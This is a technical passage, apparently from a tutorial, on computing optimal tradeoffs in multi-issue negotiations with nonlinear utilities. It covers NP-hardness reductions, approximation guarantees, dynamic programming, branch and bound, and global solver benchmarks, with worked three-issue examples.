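A mediator can also work with exchange rates between the issues. In *Generating Pareto Solutions in Two-Party Negotiations by Adjusting Artificial Constraints* (Ehtamo, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 1999), the mediator restricts the parties to an artificial plane through the space of packages and adjusts the plane until it is tangent to both parties' indifference curves at the same package. For the workshops, one such plane is the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, on which workshop a can exchange machine time for timber one for one. Each workshop's favourite package on that line is again the split into fifths.

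All of these methods rely on slopes, which can be misleading when returns increase. If utility is x² per issue and the agents split each of two equally valued issues in half, their gradients are exactly opposed and both marginal ratios equal 1. A mediator using the procedure above would stop there, with each agent's utility at 0.5, although a small trade in either direction would help both agents and giving each agent all of one issue would double their utilities.

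## Why other nonlinear utilities make the tradeoff hard

When both utilities are x², the mediator gets stuck at the even split because slopes describe only the immediate surroundings of a package. With diminishing returns, that local information is enough, because every local optimum is also global. Without diminishing returns, the agent faces a global optimisation problem, in which it has to compare packages that lie far apart and needs some way of knowing that it hasn't overlooked a better one.

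If a problem has only a few local optima, the agent can find them all and take the best. The problem becomes hard when the number of local optima grows exponentially with the number of issues and the agent has no quick way to rule most of them out. We can use complexity theory to show that a quick way probably doesn't exist.

### What NP-hardness means

Computer scientists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, the size is the number of issues and the number of digits in their weights. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that fast algorithms can answer. The class NP contains the questions for which a fast algorithm can check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes much longer. "Is there a package worth at least 7 to a that b would accept?" is in NP, since anyone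 who has the package can add up its utility to each agent.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, in which case no fast algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem. The usual way to show that a problem is NP-hard is a reduction, which converts every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, so that solving the new problem also solves the old one.

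The claim that exponential time is unavoidable is stronger than NP-hardness, though people often treat the two as the same. The Exponential Time Hypothesis makes this stronger claim about 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of logical conditions with three terms each. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal AI system had disproved the hypothesis. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that disproving the hypothesis would not prove that P equals NP.

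### The subset-sum problem inside a tradeoff

The tradeoff problem contains the subset-sum problem as soon as one agent has increasing returns. Subset-sum is the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers on a list add up exactly to a given target. Levi, Perakis and Romero (2014), in *A continuous knapsack problem with separable convex utilities*, proved that the underlying optimisation problem is NP-hard while studying how to allocate subsidies among competing producers. A short version of their argument works for negotiations.

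Let b value issue $c$ at $w_c$ per unit, where $w_c$ is a whole number, and let a value a share $x_c$ of it at $w_c x_c^2$:

$$U_a = \sum_{c=1}^{m} w_c\,x_c^2, \qquad U_b = \sum_{c=1}^{m} w_c\,(1 - x_c).$$

Write $S$ for the sum of all the weights minus b's fallback utility. Agent b accepts a package only if the shares that a keeps satisfy $\sum w_c x_c \le S$. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so

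$$U_a = \sum_{c=1}^{m} w_c\,x_c^2 \;\le\; \sum_{c=1}^{m} w_c\,x_c \;\le\; S.$$

Agent a can reach $S$ only if both inequalities are equalities. This requires every share to be 0 or 1, the only solutions of $x^2 = x$, and the weights of the issues a keeps to add up to $S$. An algorithm that solved every tradeoff problem of this kind could therefore solve every subset-sum problem by computing a's best package and checking whether it is worth $S$. With two rounds, b's fallback is δ times the sum of the weights, so a suitable discount factor produces any target.

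The argument works whichever agent has the increasing returns. If a's utility is linear and b values its share of each issue at $w_c(1-x_c)^2$, then by the same inequality a must give up at least $F_b$, and it can give up exactly $F_b$ only if some subset of the weights sums to $F_b$.

Goldberg, Poss and Marmor (2025), in *Robust Extensible Bin Packing and Revisiting the Convex Knapsack Problem*, prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when each utility function has only two straight pieces, the first of which is flat. A workshop has such a utility if the first hours on a machine are spent on setup and every hour after that is worth the same.

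### Three issues with six local optima

Suppose there are three issues with weights 3, 5 and 6, two rounds, and δ = 0.5. Agent b's fallback is 0.5 × 14 = 7, and $S$ is also 7. No subset of the weights adds up to 7, so agent a cannot reach a utility of 7.

To find out how close it can get, agent a can use the ratio of marginal utilities, which in this example is $2x_c$. This ratio is the utility a loses per unit that b gains, and it falls as a gives up more of an issue. Agent a never does best by leaving two issues split. If it trades more of one for less of the other while keeping b's utility constant, its own utility is a convex function of the amount traded. That function is highest at one end of the range, where at least one of the two issues is no longer split. A best package therefore splits at most one issue, and only six packages of that kind give b exactly 7.

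| Issue a keeps whole | What a keeps of the split issue | a's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Issue 3 | 1/3 of issue 1 | 6.33 |
| Issue 2 | 2/3 of issue 1 | 6.33 |
| Issue 3 | 1/5 of issue 2 | 6.20 |
| Issue 1 | 4/5 of issue 2 | 6.20 |
| Issue 2 | 1/3 of issue 3 | 5.67 |
| Issue 1 | 2/3 of issue 3 | 5.67 |

Agent a can get a utility of at most 6.33, for example by keeping all of the third issue and one third of the first. More than one allocation gives this maximum, so in this case nonlinear utilities do leave the outcome undetermined, as Fatima and colleagues suspected they could.

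All six packages are local optima. In each, the ratio is 2 on the issue agent a keeps whole, 0 on the issue it has given up, and between 0 and 2 on the issue that is split. In any small exchange, agent a gives up a slice with a higher ratio for one with a lower ratio, so its utility falls at first, even if a larger exchange in the same direction would raise it. An agent that starts from the package worth 5.67 and tries only small changes will stay there.

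The rule of equal ratios, which finds the best package under diminishing returns, does even worse. An agent a that follows it halves all three issues. Every ratio is then 1, and a's utility is 3.5, the lowest it can get from any package that leaves b with exactly 7.

If the third weight is 8 instead of 6 and the shape of the utilities stays the same, b's fallback and $S$ both rise to 8. A perfect division now exists. Agent a gets the full 8 by keeping either the third issue or the first two.

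With three issues, a can draw up the table by hand. For an odd number $m$ of issues with nearly equal weights and the same δ, the number of local optima with one split issue is

$$m \binom{m-1}{(m-1)/2},$$

which is 6 for three issues, about 3.9 million for 21 and about 4.8 billion for 31.

### Interdependence

In the examples so far, a's favourite package was always the one in which it kept everything. When issues are interdependent, an agent may not even be able to work out which package it likes best. In *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, Ito, Hattori and Klein give the example of engineers negotiating over the design of a car. The engineers can't just add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine, because the value of each depends on how well it fits the other.

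Suppose the workshops have to schedule several of a's jobs on the shared machine, each on Monday or Tuesday. Some pairs of jobs get in each other's way if they run on the same day. Workshop b doesn't mind which job runs when, so every schedule gives it its fallback. Let $x_i$ be 1 if job $i$ runs on Monday and 0 if it runs on Tuesday, and let a gain 1 for every conflicting pair that it manages to keep apart:

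$$U_a = \sum_{(i,j)} \big[\,x_i(1-x_j) + x_j(1-x_i)\,\big],$$

where the sum runs over the conflicting pairs. If five jobs conflict in a ring, each with the next, a can separate at most four of the five pairs, because going round a ring of odd length while alternating between two days always leaves two neighbours on the same day.

In general this is the maximum-cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem. The goal is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Here the jobs are the nodes and the conflicts are the links.

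The problem stays hard even if the issues are divisible. If a job can run partly on each day, the formula still applies, and a's utility is linear in $x_i$ when the other jobs are fixed. Agent a can therefore move each split job in turn entirely to one day or the other without losing utility, so some best schedule splits no job. Since utility in this example is linear in each issue separately, the hardness comes entirely from the terms that multiply one share by another.

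Interdependence also makes the problem hard when the numbers are small, whereas the subset-sum argument needs weights with many digits to produce hard instances. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a convex problem with linked variables is NP-hard even with small numbers, by a reduction from the problem of finding a clique, a group of nodes that all have direct links to each other. Suppose the issues in a negotiation are delivery routes, each joining two depots. Agent b values every route at 1, and its fallback lets agent a keep ten of them. Agent a earns 1 at each end of each route it keeps, but the first unit it earns at any depot goes on running costs. Ten whole routes therefore earn agent a 20 minus the number of depots they touch. They must touch at least five, so agent a can earn 15 only if there are five depots with a direct route between every two of them. Splitting routes between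 the agents cannot raise the maximum. With larger groups of depots, agent a has to solve the general clique problem to find its best package.

### Indivisible issues

If the issues are indivisible, the tradeoff is hard even with linear utilities, as Fatima and colleagues showed in 2007. The subset-sum argument covers this case too. Agent a must now deal in whole issues, which it already prefers to do under increasing returns. Every share is then 0 or 1, so $x^2 = x$ and it doesn't matter whether agent a's utility is curved.

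If both agents weight the issues 3, 5 and 6, and a has linear utility and can split issues, it keeps exactly 7. With increasing returns, it gets 6.33. If its utility is linear but it can't split issues, its best option is to keep the third issue, for a utility of 6. Agent b then gets 8, one more than its fallback, and a can't recover the difference. With weights 3, 5 and 8, a gets 8 in all three cases.

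### How close a fast method can get

An agent that can't find the best package quickly may settle for one that is provably close. When utilities are separable with increasing returns, or when issues are indivisible and utilities are linear, it can use a fully polynomial approximation scheme. Such an algorithm finds a package within any chosen relative error ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in the number of issues and 1/ε. Fatima and colleagues use one for indivisible issues that takes time proportional to $m/\varepsilon^2$ per round. For divisible issues, Goldberg and colleagues cite a scheme published in 2019 that takes time proportional to $m^4/\varepsilon^2$ and does not require the function for each issue to be convex.

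In the subset-sum family, when there are many issues, a can hand them over in any order until b has enough and still do nearly as well as possible. If a keeps a share $f$ of the one issue it splits, and that issue has weight $w$, its utility falls short of $S$ by $w f(1-f)$, which is at most $w/4$. With 100 issues of roughly equal weight and $S$ equal to half the total, a gets at least about 99.5% of the best possible utility this way, and the hard part is finding the last half per cent.

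Maximum cut is different. Tossing a coin for each job separates half of the conflicting pairs on average, and for a long time nobody could guarantee much more. Goemans and Williamson then found an algorithm that guarantees about 0.878 of the optimum on average. It works in two steps:

1. Give each job a direction in a space of many dimensions, instead of a day, and choose the directions so that conflicting jobs point as far apart as possible. A pair at angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 1 for opposite directions and 0 for equal ones. This relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.
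2. Cut the space in two with a random plane through the origin, and put all the jobs on one side on Monday and the rest on Tuesday. The plane separates a pair at angle θ with probability θ/π.

For the ring of five jobs, the best directions put neighbours 144 degrees apart. The plane separates each conflicting pair with probability 0.8, so it separates four of the five pairs on average, which is the optimum. For any angle θ between two directions, θ/π is at least 0.87856 times (1 − cos θ)/2, and the ratio is lowest at about 134 degrees. The relaxed optimum is at least as high as the real one, so the algorithm separates on average at least 0.87856 times as many pairs as the best schedule. *Tight approximability of MAX 2-SAT* (2023) describes this ratio as still the best known.

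No fast method can guarantee more, unless P = NP. The reason involves unique games, which are systems of conditions on pairs of variables. Each variable has a fixed number of possible values, and under each condition the value of one variable determines the value of the other. If all the conditions are compatible, one can easily find a solution by trying each value for one variable and following the conditions from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the problem becomes NP-hard when even a small fraction of the conditions conflict. According to this Unique Games Conjecture, no fast algorithm can always distinguish systems in which nearly all the conditions can hold together from systems in which almost none can, unless P = NP.

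Khot, Kindler and colleagues (2005), in *Optimal Inapproximability Results for MAX-CUT and Other 2-Variable CSPs?*, gave a reduction from unique games to maximum cut. If the unique games conjecture is true, the reduction implies that guaranteeing any ratio above the Goemans-Williamson ratio is NP-hard. The argument also needed the Majority Is Stablest theorem, which Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved. Without the conjecture, the lowest proven upper bound was 16/17, or about 0.941, which left open the possibility of a considerably better algorithm.

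On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture found by one of its models. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The release also includes a proof of the maximum-cut limit that does not rely on the conjecture and, according to the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), holds even for simple unweighted networks. The limit therefore applies to the workshops even if every conflict between jobs counts the same.

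The ceiling limits what an algorithm can guarantee for every instance, and an agent may do much better on the one it has. With other interdependent utilities, however, an agent cannot count on any guarantee. Suppose a design is worth 1 to a if it meets all of a long list of technical conditions and 0 otherwise. Since a design that fails any condition is worth nothing, a method that guaranteed even 1% of the optimum would have to return a working design whenever one exists, and would therefore solve 3SAT.

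### Whether approximation is the only option

The 2006 claim by Fatima and colleagues does not hold for all nonlinear utilities. It fails for concave ones, where rounding is the only remaining error. *The nonlinear knapsack problem* proves that maximising a separable concave function under a single capacity limit is about as complex as maximising a linear one, whether the quantities are continuous or in whole units.

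The claim also fails for small problems, however irregular the agents' utilities are. NP-hardness describes how running time grows with the size of the problem, so it may not matter when there are few issues. If a has convex separable utilities and b's are linear, a only needs to compare packages with at most one split issue. With ten issues, there are at most 5,120 ways to choose the split issue and decide who gets each of the others, and a computer can check them all in well under a second.

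With 40 issues, there are about a trillion ways to choose which ones to keep. A method from the 1970s decides whether a perfect division exists by splitting the list in half, computing the roughly one million possible sums for each half, and looking for a pair of sums, one from each half, that add up to the required total. For $m$ issues, this takes on the order of $2^{m/2}$ steps. The *OpenAI Math Collection* lists an algorithm that reduces this to $2^{0.49m}$, which is still exponential. Using the problem's structure can help far more. Dynamic programming is fast when the weights are small whole numbers, and when the issues form loosely linked groups, an agent can often split the problem into smaller ones.

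Worst-case hardness is also little evidence that typical instances are hard. Thirty issues with three-digit weights have about a billion subsets but fewer than 30,000 possible totals, so on average tens of thousands of subsets share each total. Perfect divisions, or divisions that are off by one, are then plentiful. The subset-sum problem is difficult only when the weights have so many digits that no subset adds up to most of the totals, and few negotiators know their preferences to ten decimal places. In experiments by Goldberg and colleagues, a dynamic program for their convex problem could be significantly faster than advanced commercial-style solvers for general integer problems.

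This is not true of every separable problem. *Heuristic algorithms for the general nonlinear separable knapsack problem* calls the general nonconvex case very difficult in practice as well as in theory. There is even less reason to expect problems with interdependent issues to be easy, since the clique problem stays hard when the weights are small.

Fatima and colleagues support their claim partly by citing Horst and Tuy's textbook on global optimisation, but much of that book is about deterministic methods that come within any chosen tolerance of the global optimum if they run for long enough. Their later paper, *An analysis of feasible solutions for multi-issue negotiation involving non-linear utility functions*, is more careful, saying that finding equilibrium strategies for the package deal is "not always computationally easy".

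The 2006 claim is defensible if it means that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the exact best package in polynomial time for every instance with increasing returns or with products of shares. The problem can also be hard with linear utilities if the issues are indivisible. For some interdependent utilities, the claim's suggestion to approximate instead is too optimistic, because a fast approximation with a useful guarantee may not exist either.

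## Approximating utilities that add up across issues

When utilities are separable but not concave, the issues still affect one another only through b's fallback utility, so an agent can approximate each issue's curve separately. With one straight line per issue, the tradeoff is as easy to compute as in the linear case, but the error can be large. Using several line segments per issue makes the error much smaller, but the agent must again search through combinations of segments. Branch and bound refines the approximation only where doing so could change the solution, and stops once the error is provably below a chosen tolerance.

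### One straight line per issue

In their 2009 paper on nonlinear utilities, Fatima and colleagues replace each curve with a straight line and then apply the greedy rule. They prove that this gives an ε-approximate equilibrium, in which neither agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If no line is ever further than η from its curve, then in round $t$

$$\varepsilon = 2m\eta\,\delta^{t-1}.$$

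The proof is short. Let $U_a$ be a's true utility before discounting and $L_a$ its linearised version. Each of the $m$ issues contributes an error of at most η, so the two never differ by more than $m\eta$. Now consider all the packages whose linearised utility to b is at least b's fallback. Let $\hat{x}$ be the one that the greedy rule selects, and $x^*$ the one with the highest true utility for a. Then

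$$U_a(\hat{x}) \;\ge\; L_a(\hat{x}) - m\eta \;\ge\; L_a(x^*) - m\eta \;\ge\; U_a(x^*) - 2m\eta.$$

The first and last steps use the error bound. The middle step holds because $\hat{x}$ is the package with the highest linearised utility. By round $t$, everything has shrunk to $\delta^{t-1}$ of its original value, including a's possible loss.

The three-issue example with weights 3, 5 and 6 shows how loose this guarantee can be. Agent a values a share $x_c$ at $w_c x_c^2$, b's utility is linear, b's fallback is 7, and a's best package is worth 6.33 to a. The natural line for issue $c$ runs from 0 to $w_c$. It overstates a's utility by $w_c(x_c - x_c^2)$, which peaks at $w_c/4$ for a half share. For the third issue that is 1.5, so η = 1.5 and the guarantee in round 1 is that a loses at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. This is more than the 6.33 a has to lose, so the guarantee is worthless here. Lowering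 each line by $w_c/8$ spreads the error evenly above and below the curve, which halves η without changing a's choice of package. The guarantee falls to 4.5, which is still more than two thirds of the optimum.

The greedy rule does much better than that. After linearisation both agents have the weights 3, 5 and 6, so all the ratios are 1 and agent a can give up the issues in any order. The six possible orders lead to the six local optima, worth between 5.67 and 6.33, and an agent that picks an order at random gets 6.07 on average. A general-purpose solver might do worse, because halving every issue also gives the maximum linearised utility of 7. The solver could therefore return that package as optimal, although its true value to agent a is 3.5.

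### When the other agent refuses

The proof has a gap that matters more than the size of ε. Both packages, $\hat{x}$ and $x^*$, come from the set that b would accept if b's utility were linear. If b's utility is nonlinear, b's true utility from $\hat{x}$ can be lower than its fallback, and b then rejects the offer.

Swapping the two utilities in the example shows the loss this can cause. Agent a's utility is then linear, and b values a share $1-x_c$ at $w_c(1-x_c)^2$. With two rounds and δ = 0.5, b's fallback is still 7. Suppose a offers b all of issue 2 and two thirds of issue 1. Under the linear approximation, b gets 5 + 2 = 7 and should accept. But b's true utility is 5 + 3 × 4/9 = 6.33, so b refuses, takes everything in round 2 and gets 7, while a gets nothing. By the comparison in the proof, a's loss would be zero, because a's own utility has no linearisation error.

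Agent a can avoid this by checking the offer against b's actual curve before making it. Here, raising b's share of issue 1 from 0.667 to 0.816 brings b's true utility to 7. Agent a then keeps 6.55, the most it can get from any package that b accepts. In general, this repair ensures only that b will accept the offer, and another package may be better for a.

If b has diminishing returns, the error has the opposite sign. A line from 0 to $w_c$ lies below a concave curve, so b gets more utility than the linear estimate and always accepts, but a concedes more than necessary. When the two workshops have square-root utilities, a gives up three quarters of the machine week under this approximation. This gives b 1.73, although 1.5 would have been enough, and leaves a with 2.50 instead of a possible 2.72. In negotiations with more than two rounds, the fallback is also an estimate because it comes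 from the next round's approximate offer.

### A guarantee that doesn't grow with the number of issues

The greedy rule splits at most one issue, and the lines are exact for the others. When b's utility is linear, a therefore loses at most the largest error on any single issue, which is 1.5 here. The bound $2m\eta$ is larger because it allows for the largest possible error on every issue at once.

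In *Bounding Duality Gap for Separable Problems with Linear Constraints*, Udell and Boyd (2014) prove a version of this for curves of any shape. They replace each function with its envelope, which for a maximisation problem is the lowest concave function that never lies below the original. If the curve is convex, the envelope is the straight line between its ends. If the curve is S-shaped, the envelope starts as a straight line and then follows the curve from the point where the two touch, which Udell and Boyd find by bisection. For example, a utility of $3x^2 - 2x^3$ has increasing returns up to a half share and diminishing returns after that. Its envelope is a line of slope 1.125 up to a three-quarters share and the curve itself after that, and it is never more than 0.125 above the utility.

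Replacing the utilities with their envelopes makes the problem concave, so an agent can solve it quickly. Udell and Boyd show that at least one solution to this problem loses no more than the sum of the k largest errors on individual issues, where k is the number of linear constraints that link the issues. A tradeoff has one such constraint, b's fallback. With 100 issues of weight 6, the loss is then at most 1.5, whereas $2m\eta$ would be 300. They also use all-or-nothing functions to show that no smaller bound holds in general. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) reviews related bounds, which rest on a theorem that any point in the smoothed sum of many irregular sets can be reached by smoothing only a few of them.

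The bound does not cover every solution of the envelope problem. Udell and Boyd give an example in which the loss from an equal split grows in proportion to the number of issues, while a corner of the solution set is optimal. The halved package worth 3.5 fails for the same reason. They fix this by solving a second problem, which optimises a random linear function over all the tied solutions. With probability one, this second problem has a single solution, which is a corner that satisfies the bound. An agent that uses the greedy rule with linear utilities doesn't need this step, because the rule always ends at a corner.

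### Several line segments per issue

An agent that needs more accuracy can divide each curve into $k$ equal intervals and draw a separate line across each. For $w_c x_c^2$, the largest error falls from $w_c/4$ to

$$\frac{w_c}{4k^2}.$$

Ten segments per issue reduce η in the example from 1.5 to 0.015, and the guarantee from 9 to 0.09. The number of segments needed per issue grows slowly with the number of issues. For 30 issues with weights of at most 6, a guarantee of 0.1 requires 30 segments per issue.

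For concave curves, the greedy rule still works if the agent treats each segment as a small issue. The first segments of each issue are the steepest, so the agent keeps them in the right order. With increasing returns, the last segments are the steepest. If each issue has ten segments, the last tenth is worth 19 times as much to agent a as the first, so a greedy rule would keep the last tenth of every issue, even though an agent can't get that value without holding the other nine tenths.

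To rule this out, the agent describes its share as a weighted average of the breakpoints 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and its utility as the same weighted average of the curve's values there. Only two neighbouring breakpoints may have weights above zero. Without that condition, the agent could describe a half share as the average of 0 and 1, which would give a utility of $w_c/2$ instead of the true $w_c/4$. The approximation would then be a single line again, despite the extra breakpoints.

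The neighbour condition is called a special ordered set of type 2, and many solvers for mixed-integer problems (problems in which some variables must be whole numbers) accept it directly. Goldberg and colleagues describe it as a well-established way to model curves with few breakpoints. The solver first ignores the condition, then picks an issue that violates it and considers two cases, one with no weight to the left of some breakpoint and one with no weight to the right. An agent can also use yes-or-no variables to mark which segment its share lies in. Either way, each issue has ten possible segments, so there are 1,000 combinations for three issues and $10^{20}$ for twenty. A solver can usually rule out most of these without examining them.

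With weights of 3, 5 and 6, ten segments are enough for the approximation to find a true optimum. One of the two best packages in the ten-segment problem is to keep issue 3 and a third of issue 1, which has an estimated value of 6.34 and a true value of 6.33.

### Dynamic programming over a grid

Dynamic programming solves a problem by building up a table of answers to smaller ones. It suits separable utilities because a only needs to remember how much it has withheld from b so far, and not how it did so. Suppose b's utility is linear with whole-number weights. Let $V_c(s)$ be the most a can get from the first $c$ issues while withholding at most $s$ units of b's utility. If a keeps $k$ of the $w_c$ units in issue $c$, then

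$$V_c(s) = \max_{0 \le k \le \min(s,\,w_c)} \left[\, V_{c-1}(s-k) + u_c\!\left(\frac{k}{w_c}\right) \right],$$

with $V_0(s) = 0$. Agent a fills the table one issue at a time, up to the total $S$ that it can withhold without making b refuse. In the example, $S$ is 7.

| Units withheld, at most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 only | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
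| Issues 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 3 | 3.20 | 5 | 5.33 | 6.33 |

For the third issue, a only needs the entry for $s = 7$. Keeping the whole issue is worth 6, plus 0.33 from the one remaining unit in the second row, for a total of 6.33. Keeping none of it leaves all 7 units for the first two issues, which is also worth 6.33. These are the two optimal packages. The result is exact even though the grid only allows whole units, because some best package splits at most one issue, and when all the weights and $S$ are whole numbers, that split must also fall at a whole unit.

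The recursion works for any shape of $u_c$, including curves with jumps. It takes at most on the order of $mS^2$ steps, the same bound that *The nonlinear knapsack problem* gives for concave functions of whole-number variables. The number of steps depends on the number of digits in the weights. For 30 issues with weights around 5, $S$ is about 75. If the weights have two decimal places, $S$ is 7,500 grid units and the table takes roughly 110 million steps, which a computer can easily handle. Each further decimal place multiplies the number of steps by a hundred.

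If b's utility is curved too, a can restrict the shares to a grid and index the table by b's utility from the issues settled so far, rounded down. Rounding down ensures that b gets its fallback, though it gives b slightly more than necessary.

When a has increasing returns and b's utility is linear, a needs to split at most one issue, which saves work. The agent builds a table for whole issues only and then tries each issue as the split one. A naive implementation needs a separate table for each candidate. Goldberg and colleagues avoid this for utilities that are flat at first and then rise in a straight line. The rising part of the split issue's utility is then never steeper than that of any issue a keeps whole. If a sorts the issues by this slope, one table serves all the candidates, and the calculation takes about as long as for an ordinary knapsack. With a coarser grid, the same program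 comes within a relative error ε of the optimum in time proportional to $m^2/\varepsilon$. In the experiments where their program could run faster than Gurobi, a commercial solver, it used a single processor thread, while Gurobi could use up to 32.

### Branch and bound

A fixed grid has the same spacing everywhere, even in regions that contain no good package. Spatial branch and bound avoids searching such regions finely by dividing the space of packages into boxes, calculating an upper bound on a's utility in each, and discarding every box whose bound is no higher than a's utility from the best package found so far. The bound comes from a relaxation, an easier problem whose optimum is at least as high as the true one. For increasing returns, a suitable relaxation replaces the utility curve in each box with the straight line between its endpoints. If a's share of issue $c$ runs from $l$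 to $u$ in the box, the line's error is at most $w_c(u-l)^2/4$, so halving the box's width divides this maximum error by four.

For the weights 3, 5 and 6 it works as follows:

1. The first box contains all packages. The relaxation gives a bound of 7. Suppose the greedy rule's package is issue 3 and a third of issue 1, with a true value of 6.33. The optimum is then between 6.33 and 7.
2. The agent divides the box where the line was inaccurate, at a one-third share of issue 1. Each half still has a bound of 7, because the lines for the other two issues haven't changed.
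3. In the half where a keeps at most a third of issue 1, the next package keeps issue 3 and a fifth of issue 2. The agent divides this half at a one-fifth share of issue 2.
4. One of the resulting boxes holds the packages in which a keeps at most a third of issue 1 and a fifth of issue 2. The most that a can have there is all of issue 3, worth 6, and one unit of issue 1, worth 0.33. The bound equals the value of the package already found, so the agent discards the box.

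With one way of breaking ties, the agent examines 13 boxes, including the first, before none is left. This proves that no package is worth more than 6.33. An agent short of time can stop early and lose at most the gap, which is the difference between the highest remaining bound and the value of the best package found so far.

*Global Optimization of Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs* (Bestuzheva, 2024) separates the search for good feasible packages from the search for good bounds. Both become harder if b's utility is curved. The relaxation must not exclude any package that b would accept, so it has to overestimate b's utility as well as a's. Its solution may then be a package that b would refuse, in which case the solver has to look for acceptable packages by other means, such as local search.

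Convergence also requires limits on the variables. The *BARON User Manual* (Sahinidis, 2026) lists finite lower and upper bounds on the nonlinear expressions among the conditions under which BARON, a commercial solver, can identify a global optimum. A tradeoff over divisible issues easily meets this condition, since every share lies between 0 and 1 and the utilities are normally finite. However, no condition of this kind can rule out exponential growth in the number of boxes as the number of issues increases.

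### What current solvers can handle

An agent can write down the utilities as formulas and pass the tradeoff problem to a global solver instead of programming any of this itself. Gurobi, SCIP, BARON and FICO Xpress Global all accept such problems. *Solving MINLPs to global optimality with FICO® Xpress Global* (Belotti, Berthold and colleagues, 2025) describes Xpress Global as a combination of a solver for linear mixed-integer problems and a local nonlinear solver.

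SCIP 10.0 came out in November 2025. In *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) tested it on 169 nonlinear problems with five random seeds each. They counted a problem as solved when the relative gap reached 0.01% or the absolute gap reached one millionth. Excluding runs with numerically inconsistent results, SCIP solved 802 of 809 runs within an hour, in about 18 seconds on average. The test set contains only problems that earlier releases could already solve, so this success rate overstates how well SCIP handles nonlinear problems in general.

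Hans Mittelmann's independent benchmarks are less encouraging. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* shows that in December 2025 BARON solved 79% of 200 mixed-integer nonlinear problems, SHOT 76% and LINDO 58%. On 53 continuous problems with nonconvex quadratic functions, in September 2025, BARON solved 66% and SCIP 9.2.1 solved 26%. Each of those 53 problems was solved by at least one solver, so trying several can help.

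Gurobi is missing from these comparisons because it withdrew in August 2024, according to Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*. It added global methods for nonlinear problems in versions 11.0 (November 2023) and 12.0 (November 2024). By the company's own figures, version 13.0 solved mixed-integer nonlinear problems about 2.5 times as fast as 12.0. Version 14.0, released in November 2026, is more than twice as fast again, according to Gurobi's *What's New*. Users should check which mode they are running, because since version 13.0 Gurobi also has a mode that finds only local optima for nonconvex continuous problems. For the weights 3, 5 and 6, a local optimum could be a package worth 5.67.

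The number of variables does not reliably predict how long a solver will take. *Global Nonconvex Optimization with Integer Variables* (2025) reports a 20-variable problem that BARON solved in 0.12 seconds and SCIP in 2.56 seconds. On a 50-variable problem, SCIP finished in 43 seconds, while BARON reached the one-hour limit. On two versions of a 40-variable problem, neither solver finished within an hour.

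Separable tradeoffs should be easier than most of these benchmark problems, since they have no products of different shares and only one constraint that ties the issues together. Solvers also recognise some of their special forms. The Optimization Firm's *BARON Release Notes* say that BARON has, since December 2024, recognised problems that minimise a concave function over a region with flat sides. A tradeoff takes this form when a has increasing returns and b's utility is linear, because maximising a's convex utility is the same as minimising its negative, which is concave. An agent may need an exact answer to decide whether a perfect division exists, but with the usual tolerance of 0.01% it can often stop long before settling that question.

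SCIP 10.0 has a new mode that solves mixed-integer linear problems without rounding errors and writes a certificate that independent programs can check. It doesn't accept curved utilities, but it can handle line-segment approximations of them if all the numbers are rational. The certificate applies to the approximate problem and doesn't cover the error from replacing the curves with line segments.

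### Choosing a method

If both utilities are concave, these approximations are unnecessary because the search for equal ratios already finds the best package. If a has increasing returns, b's utility is linear and there are no more than about ten issues, the simplest method is to check every package with at most one split issue.

With hundreds of issues of similar weight and linear utility for b, one line per issue is usually enough, because the loss is at most the largest error on a single issue, a small part of the total. This is risky with three or four issues, where one error can be a quarter of the total. An agent can reduce the risk with little extra computation by trying several orders for tied issues and keeping the best result, or by improving the package with a local search, as *Heuristic algorithms for the general nonlinear separable knapsack problem* proposes.

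For a few dozen issues, dynamic programming is the better choice when the weights have only two or three digits, whatever the shape of a's utility curves. Its running time is predictable, which helps in a negotiation with a deadline because the agent has to solve one tradeoff for each of the $n-1$ rounds before the last. A global solver suits problems where the weights have more digits or both sides have curved utilities. Its running time is hard to predict, so the agent should set a time limit and check the gap when it expires. If the gap is 2% of a's utility, more computation can't raise that utility by more than 2%.

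There is little point in solving to a gap much smaller than the error in the weights. If agent a knows b's weights only to within 5%, it gains nothing from proving a package optimal to the fourth decimal place. It should instead add a margin to b's fallback, because an offer that falls just short of the fallback can lose agent a the whole deal, while a slightly suboptimal package loses it only a little utility.

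## Handling issues whose values depend on each other

Methods that use line segments or dynamic programming tables need a separate utility curve for each issue, which interdependent issues don't have. Fatima and colleagues prove that the package deal remains the best procedure for their linear form of interdependence, so splitting up the negotiation doesn't solve the problem there.

Interdependence can make the optimal tradeoff very hard to compute, but many negotiations are easier than the worst case. If each issue depends on only a few others, an agent can often split the problem into parts and still find the exact optimum. If the dependence is widespread but mild, the agent can average it out and treat the utility as additive.

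### Products of choices and weighted constraints

For yes/no issues, let $x_c$ be 1 if the answer on issue $c$ is yes and 0 if it is no. A utility is k-additive if it is a sum of terms that each involve at most $k$ issues:

$$U(x) = \sum_{c} \alpha_c x_c + \sum_{c<d} \alpha_{cd}\, x_c x_d + \sum_{c<d<e} \alpha_{cde}\, x_c x_d x_e + \dots$$

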